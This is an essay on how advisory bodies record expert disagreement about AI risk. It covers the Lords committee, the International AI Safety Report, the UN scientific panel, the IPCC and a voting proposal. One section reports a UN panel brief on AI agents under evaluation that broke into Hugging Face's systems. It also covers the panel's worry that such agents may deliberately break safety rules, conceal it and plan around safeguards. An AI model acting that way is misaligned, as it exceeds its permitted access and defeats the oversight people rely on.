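# Institutional mechanisms for keeping rival positions on AI risk visible in policy making

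## What it means to keep rival positions visible

People who advise governments on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its harms matter most, how likely those harms are, how soon they may come and what policy they justify. A position on AI risk is a set of answers to these questions. Governments hear the rival positions through parliamentary committees, panels of scientists, expert commissions and regulators' staff, and each body is usually expected to produce a single report.

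The body's rules then determine what happens to the disagreement. They may require members to argue until everyone accepts the wording, or let the majority publish its view, either alone or with the objections next to it. A minister who receives one agreed text cannot tell whether twelve experts believed it or seven believed it and five gave way. But interested parties can exploit open disagreement, and where any member may block a decision, a dispute about evidence can prevent any decision.

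### Four positions on AI risk

On 21 November 2024 the House of Lords, the UK's upper house, debated for nearly two hours its Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report on the technology behind chatbots. The debate covered most of the range of opinion on AI risk. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the official record, reports that the science minister, Lord Vallance, said experts hotly debate whether AI threatens human survival. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who says it is time to confront the existential dangers; Yann LeCun, then a scientist at Meta, who has called such fears "preposterously ridiculous"; and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and wants a middle way.

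Hinton stands for the position that loss of control over AI, or a catastrophe that AI makes possible, is a serious risk and close enough to need policy now. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, argued for it in the debate. He said that capabilities are growing fast, that systems that exceed human intellect would carry far greater risks than today's, and that medicine and defence already work under guard-rails of this kind.

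Others hold that present harms deserve priority. The critics whom the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard or cited complained that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable output. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, suspected that large firms might deliberately distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks" while using their economic weight to influence regulation.

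A further position takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, as organisations slowly learn to use it. They want governments to manage it gradually and build resilience. Part of this was already British policy. Vallance had compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and had left its use in particular sectors to their existing regulators.

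The last group sees slow development as the larger danger. Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, told the House that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities, and that a country focused only on managing risks would fall behind bolder competitors.

Hardly anyone in the debate held only one of these positions. Knight agreed with the committee that an AI-triggered catastrophe was not imminent and that ministers should offer a more positive vision, but he also wanted rules against extinction risk and protection for the cultural industries. Stowell put opportunity first, yet her committee asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models and thought it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The committee judged catastrophic risks, which it defined as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage, unlikely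 within three years (by early 2027), but could not rule them out. It called the wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated. Vallance made the comparison with electricity but also promised binding requirements on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

Seating one person from each camp on a committee will not capture the disagreement, because the camps overlap. A single vote for or against a whole report will not capture it either. Knight could have signed most of the committee's recommendations and objected to one sentence on existential risk, so a useful record would show which sentence a member objected to.

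### Recording a view and blocking a decision

Institutions and researchers have several ways of putting disagreement on paper.

| Mechanism | What it is |
|---|---|
| Minority report | A reasoned statement by members who disagree with a body's report, published with it (in Germany, a *Sondervotum*) |
| Shadow report | A rival report that critics of an official body's process or findings publish outside it |
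| Dissent procedure | Formal steps by which staff or members can register disagreement and receive an answer |
| Adversarial review | An assessment by people whose assignment is to challenge an existing conclusion |
| Adversarial collaboration | A joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what evidence would change their minds |

An official body publishes a minority report with its own findings, so readers of the findings will come across it. The writers of a shadow report have to find their own readers, even when they make the same argument. In adversarial review, the challengers do not have to believe the objections they raise. A common form is red teaming, a structured attack on a plan or conclusion from an opponent's point of view, which the UK's Ministry of Defence uses.

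*Minority Reports*, by the philosopher Haixin Dang (2023), describes the Many Smiles Collaboration, which comes close to an adversarial collaboration. Twenty-one laboratories from more than nineteen countries tested whether people's facial expressions affect their emotions. Believers in the hypothesis, critics of it and undecided researchers designed the study together, and they agreed beforehand that anyone who rejected the result could publish a dissent as a supplement. They collected data from just under 4,000 people and concluded that mimicking a smile can start or strengthen feelings of happiness. Nobody needed the supplement, because the remaining disagreements were small enough to include in the main text. Members later reported that the arrangement had made people more confident about taking part.

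None of these mechanisms gives the dissenter power over the outcome. That power depends on the decision rule, which sets the level of agreement a body needs to act. The rule may require a simple majority, a qualified majority (a share of votes larger than half, sometimes weighted by population) or consensus. Under a consensus rule, a proposal fails if any member formally objects. An advisory body informs a decision but cannot make or block it, while a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. If the body makes no decision, the default outcome applies, which is often the existing law. Gridlock occurs when policy does not change even though most of those deciding prefer some available alternative to the default outcome.

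Dang takes the US Supreme Court as a model. The majority's opinion is binding, but justices who disagree with the result publish their reasons, as can those who reach the same result by different reasoning, so a reader can see both the ruling and the competing arguments. A dissent doesn't block the ruling, but it can improve it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that nothing did more than an impressive dissent to make a majority opinion's author refine and clarify it.

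When a panel must agree on every line, a member who disagrees holds up the text, and colleagues have an incentive to cut the disputed passage or make it vague because that is the quickest way forward. The dissenting member can therefore veto what the advice contains, even if the panel has no authority over policy.

A right to dissent does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Between 1977 and 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened panels on contested medical questions, expressly modeled on a court, and allowed minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 reports but only three minority reports. Perhaps the panels mostly agreed, or perhaps members found it awkward to dissent. We cannot tell which from the count alone, and the same difficulty will arise with any procedure that few people use.

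### The case for writing dissent down

Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue against the common view that sound expert advice must be unanimous. They hold that lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt the authority of a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity harms both deliberation and transparency. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and discussion is better when it includes a minority that the majority cannot dismiss. They propose "deliberative acceptance", a kind of agreement that is partly about substance and partly about procedure. Roughly, members let a conclusion stand as the group's own because the group argued it out properly, even if some remain unconvinced, and they report accurately who still disagrees.

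A second argument is that consensus may leave out possibilities that policymakers could use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments and works by consensus. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that this practice emphasized expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchored on those numbers. Governments had accepted the basic science by then, so they had more use for the extreme possibilities that consensus may leave out. The paper's example was the sea level projection in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. According to Dang, the scientists preparing it could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add, and left that contribution out. Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports.

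*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in *Science* from the side being criticized, called several of the critique's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk of a large rise. The sea-level case is therefore weaker evidence than its frequent retelling implies, but the general point doesn't depend on it. If experts disagree mainly about the tail of a distribution, a text they can all sign will tend to cover the tail least. Much of the argument about AI risk concerns the tail.

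In *Risky Advice*, Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argues that open disagreement need not paralyse whoever has to decide. He draws on standards for toxic substances and on disputes over genetically modified organisms and energy technologies. In his experience, it is often more accurate and more useful to accept that experts read the evidence differently and to document why. He argues that governments could still take concrete decisions, possibly more efficiently, and that the political part of each choice would be easier to see. Stirling asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and the European record on genetically modified crops will be a harder test. But he seems right about what an advisory report is for. A minister who knows that two experts disagree because only one assumes rapid progress in AI knows to watch how fast AI advances.

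Publishing dissent may also make the majority more careful. Dang cites the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who expects a committee to avoid overstating or understating its uncertainty when it knows a member may object in print.

### Manufactured doubt and false balance

The main reason for caution about keeping rival positions visible is manufactured doubt, which is disagreement that people promote to delay action rather than because the evidence supports it. *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists with ties to industry and conservative think tanks disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They could delay regulation without winning the argument, as long as the question seemed open. An official minority report would have helped them make it seem open.

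Two statements of equal length, side by side, would also have misled honest readers by making a lopsided disagreement look even, a problem known as false balance. *The 97% consensus on global warming*, a page on the climate-denial rebuttal site Skeptical Science, summarises a 2010 study of 1,372 climate researchers. Of those who published most actively, 97 to 98 per cent supported the IPCC's main conclusions, yet the public still perceived a debate among scientists. Giving both sides equal space would reinforce that misperception. It may not take much dissent to have this effect. Dang cites evidence that even modest amounts undermine public support for environmental policy.

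Dang replies that a minority report will not carry fringe views so long as the group's members respond to reasons and share a commitment to the truth. That is reasonable for a scientific collaboration that picks its own members. It helps less with a commission appointed by political parties, because its members may not meet that condition, and keeping fringe views out then depends on who is appointed. A body can still take easier precautions, such as printing how many members support each view, requiring reasons and evidence for each, and disclosing who pays whom.

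The distinction between recording dissent and letting it block a decision also helps with people who manufacture doubt to gain time. Printing their dissent directly gives them little extra time if the decision still goes ahead on schedule, although it may influence public opinion. A consensus rule, however, lets a single objector delay the decision indefinitely.

AI fits the tobacco pattern badly in two respects. First, there is no figure like 97 per cent for the disputed questions about catastrophe. Researchers have instead tried to measure the spread of expert forecasts, and a later section covers the results. Second, people suspect self-interest on both sides, so motive is a poor basis for deciding which arguments to discount. A company may play down the dangers of its product to escape regulation. But Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with its own interest in the debate, warned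 the Lords committee that large AI companies could use speculative claims of risk to build a government-protected cartel. Stowell told the House that her committee had learned to pay attention to where each message about existential threat came from, because a power struggle within the technology industry ran through the whole debate.

### The Lords' warning about narrow advice

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, warned in a February 2024 report that advice to government on AI might be drawing on too few points of view. It said regulatory capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. It added that groupthink, where nobody systematically challenges a dominant view, could have similar effects.

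The committee's evidence was a series of government decisions. In July 2023 the government disbanded the AI Council, whose work included promoting the adoption of AI. In early September it renamed its AI taskforce and announced an advisory board for it, drawn from AI research and national security. Two days later it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In November it hosted an international summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. The responsible minister, Viscount Camrose, said the government had disbanded the two bodies to be more agile, and its chief scientific adviser said the work remained balanced, whatever the public rhetoric.

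The dates show a change in who was involved, but they don't establish capture, and the committee said that nothing linked the taskforce chairman's investments to the change of policy. The committee also took a side in the dispute, since it wanted more weight given to commercial opportunity. But its recommendations would have helped any neglected position. It asked the technology department and regulators to build red teaming, systematic challenge and external critique into policy work, and urged the government to add ethicists and social scientists to the AI Safety Institute's advisers.

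The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), replied in April. The one safeguard she offered against capture was that people joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department would then manage. That part of her reply did not mention red teaming or systematic challenge, though elsewhere she promised to appoint a diverse range of "sociotechnical experts". Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May that the committee was disappointed, that protection against capture had to "go beyond declaring interests", and that new policies and standards needed structured critique from inside and outside government. Two weeks later Donelan (2024) answered that the government had brought expertise in-house without losing its impartiality, and that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

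By the November debate a new government was in office. According to Hansard, Stowell welcomed the department's publication of conflicts of interest for key senior figures. Vallance described a central AI risk function, in which officials and experts monitor and assess risks, including whether AI might come to cause harm autonomously. He announced no duty to seek out contrary views, so the committee had won some transparency about interests but no public commitment to organised challenge. Disclosure is a poor substitute for such challenge, because it shows who has paid an adviser without giving policy makers the opposing argument.

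### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow come from AI, energy and biotechnology policy, and their institutions have little in common. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable, and the Lords inquiry can serve as a trial of those questions.

1. Who may dissent? It may be members only, or staff and outsiders as well. Knight joined the committee after it had finished the report, and put his view of extinction risk to the House as an ordinary speaker.
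2. Where do readers find the dissent? His is in the record of a debate held nine months after the report came out, where few readers of the report will look for it.
3. Must anyone answer it? Donelan replied to the committee's findings chapter by chapter and still passed over red teaming, so it matters whether an answer has to meet the objection.
4. Who decides? Ministers did. The committee could only advise them.
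5. Does the decision wait? Here it did not. The AI Safety Institute was already in place when the committee reported, and it carried on while the two sides exchanged letters.

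## Two international scientific panels on AI

Two international scientific bodies now advise dozens of governments on AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, has a leading role in both. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (UN) founded in August 2025. Two of the UN panel's 40 members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were also senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Most of the other contributors differ, but because of this overlap, a minister who finds the two reports in agreement does not have two fully independent opinions.

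Both panels summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, so a member who disagrees cannot delay a law. Members can only dispute the text, and the rules for settling disputes determine how much of the disagreement governments see.

### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe what they call an "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

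The executive summary of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes only the risk of waiting for evidence. Policymakers need evidence, it explains, but by the time they have it they may be too late to act. The panel's other co-chair, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, also described the risk of acting too soon when she presented the report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations' automated transcript, she said that policy fails when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

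The omission matters because people who expect a catastrophe within a few years mostly fear waiting, while people who think slow development is the larger danger mostly fear premature rules. A summary that mentions only the risk of waiting favours the first view, intentionally or not.

If evidence will arrive too late, governments have to rely on expert judgement, and it helps to know why experts disagree. Bengio said at the launch, for example, that when economists disagree about AI's effect on the economy, it is typically because they expect different AI capabilities in the coming years. Two economists could accept every existing labour market study and still disagree about jobs. A report that included only their shared conclusions would omit the assumption that divides them, even though governments could check that assumption over time.

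### How the Safety Report settles disputes

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short list of principles and procedures, sets the rules for the Safety Report. It gives the chair nearly all the power. He decides the scope, chooses the writers and makes the final decision on the content, including the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts and should meet at least twice for each report. Its members are representatives nominated by the countries at the Bletchley summit, plus a UN nominee.

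One of the principles covers disagreement among experts at large. Reports should state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge where and why they disagree, and present the debate objectively. A separate procedure covers disputes inside the advisory panel:

1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel's members to consensus on the content.
2. If the members still disagree after meeting, the chair decides the substance.
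3. The members then see a near-final version of the report.
4. Any member who still holds a different view may have it noted in the report, in a footnote or an appendix.

Nobody votes at any stage. Even thirty members acting together could not block a sentence, because the chair may overrule them all. The chair therefore has much less reason to blur a disputed passage, since he can print a clear statement and let the objector add a note. The rules do not require him to soften the text, but he may still do so to try to keep the support of the nominees of some thirty countries.

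Only members of the advisory panel have the right to a dissenting footnote. The senior advisers for the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings about existential danger Vallance cited in the Lords, and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group. These three have some of the best-known and most carefully argued disagreements about AI risk, yet none of them can have a footnote, while a government's nominee can have one for disputing a minor point. The rules do not require dissenters to give reasons or anyone to answer them. German parliamentary commissions, by contrast, have printed minority reports with replies.

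The UK government wrote these rules only for the first report, which appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. The rules were supposed to be reviewed and updated before any further report. The change log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page lists only one update since then, on 4 July 2025, when officials revised the names of the advisory panel's members. The government still promises on that page that the report can note dissenting views. The 2024 procedure therefore seems to have formally remained in place for the 2026 edition.

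Bengio and his co-writers describe their process somewhat differently. They write that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", while the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The writers considered reviewers' comments and used them where appropriate. Their description of the process does not mention notes of dissent. This can be reconciled with the older rules, because the chair keeps ultimate responsibility in both. But a reader who finds no footnote on a page cannot tell whether the whole advisory panel agreed with it, whether a member disagreed but chose not to ask for a note, or whether members could no longer ask for one.

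The chair can also settle a dispute without any footnote by deciding what the report covers. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition drops all four and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, though it keeps chapters on the labour market and human autonomy. Bengio argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. These reasons are sensible, but people who think present harms deserve priority lost several of their main subjects, and a footnote does little to address the omission of a whole chapter.

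### One passage on progress to 2030

Much of the argument about losing control of AI depends on how fast the technology will improve. According to the 2026 edition's executive summary, current trends are consistent with continued improvement, but it is hard to predict whether the recent pace will last. In the summary's scenarios, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off (for example, because of bottlenecks in data or energy), continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself.

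The passage usefully gives causes for two of the three scenarios, so an official could monitor energy supply and how much AI research AI systems are doing. But it does not show which experts expect each scenario, or how many do. "Plausible" is also vague about the odds, since people use the word for both a one-in-twenty chance and an even one. Hinton and Kapoor could probably both sign the passage without changing their views.

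The contributor list does not help either. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular person in the writing or advisory groups. This protects contributors from being credited with opinions they do not hold, but it also prevents readers from tracing a scenario to the people who believe in it and asking them why.

Bengio said more in July, when he took questions about the UN report. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau and that "there is no evidence for that", although companies could stop making progress the following month. Other researchers see a good chance that the exponential trend will continue. Many fear an acceleration, because companies already use AI to write the code for their next models, and a system as good as the best human researchers could design an even better one. Some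 people in the companies think this could be 18 months to two years away. Bengio called himself agnostic. Journalists therefore heard which view the chair thinks the evidence least supports, and what the most worried people expect and when. The executive summary, published five months earlier, describes the three scenarios but leaves out most of this.

Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, the writers did try to be more precise. Bengio explains in his foreword that they drew on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Forecasts can show how far apart people are, but a government also needs their reasons to judge who is more likely to be right. Two more sentences in the summary would cover most of what is missing, without a new institution. One would state how many of the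 writers thought each scenario the most likely, and the other would name the assumption that separated them.

### The UN panel and its missing decision rule

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on non-military AI, and it may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties.

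The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but choosing the panel's members was harder. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them in February 2026, according to a UN information page (Minkara, 2026). The United States objected. Its representative, Lovelace, said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, according to Inquirer Plus, a Philippine news site.

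The resolution does not specify how many of the panel's 40 members must support a finding, or what should happen to the views of those who do not. Tony Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague resolution out of expediency because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles to guide the panel. That left the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules of procedure.

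In its July report the panel describes its mandate as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". Those words are not in the resolution, in which the Assembly asked only for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". But the panel has adopted this standard, so it is fair to hold the report to it.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and, according to Ressa, wrote the report in about a month and a half. In the disclaimer, they describe the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and state that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings"; by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous".

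Ressa described the report differently when she presented it. "It is the minimum we all agree on," she told reporters, and she called it the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. If so, all 40 members could endorse every point. If some could not, the reader does not know which sentences they oppose or how many members oppose them. The panel warns, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. A minister would want to know whether all 40 members stand behind that warning or whether, say, ten would have left it out.

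Ressa's account of the drafting does suggest a search for common ground. When 40 scientists from different places have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Oppenheimer and colleagues had complained of much the same tendency in the climate panel. Ressa presented it as a reason to take the report seriously, because anything that survived must be solid. That is a fair inference about what the report includes, but it doesn't cover the claims that were left out, which a reader might reasonably want to see too.

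She also assumed that the missing claims are the more alarming ones. Some members may have found the draft too alarming as it was. At an event in New York on 21 September, panel member Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee's remark that developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the latter. Barral's remark does not contradict the July report, and she and Bengio may disagree less than their remarks suggest. But a government that wants to know how panel members differ in emphasis currently has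 to rely on press coverage.

The co-chairs have had more opportunity than other members to go beyond the agreed text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a press release on the day it launched its July report. In it, Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high, and Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The release quotes no other member. A member who thinks the co-chairs overstate the danger has no equivalent place to say so.

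### The critics' case

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that the panel had presented "a smoothed broad consensus" (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They expect forty experts from many disciplines and regions to disagree, and they think a scientific panel is valuable because it can make contested understandings visible.

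The critics asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority positions. They also wanted it to publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation and responses to expert feedback. Where members disagree, they wanted the report to set out the competing views and the basis for each, in calibrated language that shows readers how strong the evidence is. They also proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, as well as pooled funding with a firewall between the panel's scientists and its secretariat.

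Some of the criticism holds up better than the rest. The critics quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than what the panel wrote. They also found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's output, as they do with climate reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, which predates the July meeting in Geneva, states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that its members have full discretion over the content of the report. This seems to resolve the doubt about government filtering, but none of the FAQ's more than thirty questions covers what happens when members disagree.

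Tucker and his co-authors also argue that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems much less thoroughly, in line with the research interests of some prominent members. The executive summary is more balanced than this suggests. Its section on risks starts with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, and covers catastrophic risks afterwards. The critics' complaint about method is stronger. The panel says it chose to focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but the critics found no explanation of how it chose or ranked them. This matters more now that the Safety Report has dropped bias, privacy and copyright and describes the UN panel as the place for broader concerns.

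Both sides have interests. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. The Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the panel's donors, has also given grants to the site that published the criticism. By Oweke's count, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. None of this shows that anyone has slanted anything, and the critics say they see no evidence of capture. But disclosing interests would be more useful if readers knew who held which view. If three of the four company employees had objected to the same paragraph, for example, readers of an unattributed consensus would not know to take that into account.

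### The first thematic brief

On 21 September, while world leaders gathered in New York, the panel released an "advance unedited version" of its first thematic brief. The brief is about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own.

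In the release, the panel gives two explanations of what went wrong. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel's "more insidious and grave concern" is that the way companies now train agents can leave them with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says the uncertainty is not evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

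The release is better than the July report in one respect, because the panel separates what happened from what might happen later. But its two explanations point to different policies. Ordinary security rules and corporate liability would address much of the problem if poor security was the main cause, but better security will not be enough if the training methods are at fault. The panel suggests that agents may one day understand safeguards and plan around them. Someone decided that this second concern was more serious. Some of the forty may have thought the first explanation sufficient, but readers cannot tell from the release.

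On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), writing from outside the panel, argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure to align the model when it should have looked at failures of corporate oversight. They accused it of sidelining tried-and-tested corporate liability in favour of abstract risks. This is a little unfair, since the panel had named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But their article serves as a small shadow report, because it offers a rival explanation of the same facts and a rival remedy. It was published two weeks after the panel's brief and on a different website, so most officials who read the brief will probably never see it.

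The same article lists the panel's "structural opacity" among its four complaints, so its authors were not satisfied three months after the July criticism. Briefs may need rules on dissent even more than annual reports do. Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny because they are produced quickly. A member could write a note of dissent in an afternoon, and readers would then know where the quick assessment was most open to challenge.

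### A proposal for two-thirds voting

Before the Assembly passed its resolution, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a fuller set of rules in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The rules included a two-thirds majority and footnotes recording dissent. Governments would vote, rather than the scientists.

Under the plan, a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report. They would have to reach consensus on it, but the norm would be to include all credible positions on an issue. The researchers thought this would make a single text easier to produce and would show readers how uncertain the experts were. The report would then go to an Advisory Council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect. Any state on the council could add a footnote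 of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council.

On a council of 40, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. If five governments dislike a paragraph on loss of control, each can record its objection in a footnote, but they need 22 others to remove the paragraph. Any 14 states can protect the experts' text, which stays by default, and this favours the scientists. Morse and colleagues compare this arrangement with treaty reservations, which let a state accept a treaty while objecting to individual paragraphs.

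The proposal has two weaknesses. The council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus, so 14 governments might block approval even though they could not change the text. Someone among the experts would also have to decide which positions are credible. If that too requires consensus, one expert could keep out a rival view by refusing to call it credible. The footnotes of dissent would not help, because individual experts are not entitled to them.

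The Assembly did not create a council of states. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a way to guide the panel, and that countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Bengio defended the separation at the July launch, saying that scientists establish what is true, governments decide what people want, and "the truth gets distorted" when the two mix. He gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example. This is a good argument against letting governments amend the text, but not against letting the forty scientists vote or letting outvoted members explain their views in notes. The Assembly could have kept both without giving governments a say.

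### How the climate panel compares

The IPCC has rules that the UN's AI panel lacks. A plenary of all its member states sets the procedures for handling conflicts of interest, preparing and approving reports, and making decisions. Governments help define the questions, and they review drafts. Scientists write the reports and must describe differing views that have good scientific support. Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

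| Body | Who settles the text | What happens to remaining disagreement | Do governments have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Advisory panel members may add a footnote or appendix | No |
| UN panel on AI | The 40 members, with no threshold in the founding resolution | A general disclaimer covers all of it | No |
| Oxford proposal | Experts draft; states can amend by two-thirds | The text includes all credible positions; any state on the council may add a footnote | Yes, by two-thirds if necessary |
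| IPCC | Scientists draft; governments approve the summary | Authors must describe well-supported differing views | Yes, for the summary |

The IPCC requires its authors to describe rival views in the chapters, but governments have to agree on every line of the summary, so each government has some power over the wording. A disagreement that the authors describe carefully in a chapter may therefore be missing from the summary, which is the part ministers are most likely to read.

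There is still a case for giving governments this role. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a 2025 paper on antimicrobial resistance, recommends that those who must act on a panel's findings help produce them and be accountable to them. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Neither AI panel has this advantage. The United States objected to how the UN chose its panel before the panel had written anything, and the panel's procedure does not require the US government to engage with its findings.

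Approval slows the reports. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, Oweke writes, and approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. An AI report that took that long would describe systems no longer in use. Morse and colleagues thought a one-year AI report could not rely on consensus as the IPCC does, so they proposed voting. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* also concludes that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels have developed.

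Written rules have nevertheless helped the IPCC correct itself. After journalists drew attention to errors in its Fourth Assessment Report, it requested a review by the InterAcademy Council, an outside body. According to an IPCC paper on its own principles, the panel then amended its procedures for preparing reports, evaluating uncertainty and handling errors. Critics of the UN's AI panel are still asking what its procedure is, so they cannot yet ask for a different one, as the IPCC's critics could.

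Governments have been able to agree that AI poses a problem while experts openly argued about how serious it was. At Bletchley Park in 2023, before either AI panel had published anything, they issued a declaration on AI safety, and one of the results was the Safety Report. Some people would nonetheless prefer the panels to aim for more consensus rather than better records of dissent. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment or declaration on protecting people from AI. If that were right, printed dissent could weaken the basis for an agreement. The Bletchley declaration is evidence against this claim, although a binding treaty may well need more expert consensus than a declaration does.

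The UN panel has some months to settle its rules. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its following session. The founding resolution does not prevent the members from giving one another the right to a signed note of dissent before then. The other report Bengio chairs already has such a rule, and on the UN panel it would cover the experts themselves.

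## Minority reports in German parliamentary commissions

The UN panel has no rule for signed notes of dissent, but in Germany such notes are an established part of parliamentary inquiries. Since 1969 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, has been able to appoint an Enquete commission to prepare its decisions on large and important subjects. Members of parliament (MPs) and outside experts sit on it together, and the experts have a full vote. The commission is only advisory. It cannot introduce legislation, and the Bundestag may ignore its recommendations, as Gill (1991) notes in *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik*, a critical account of one such commission.

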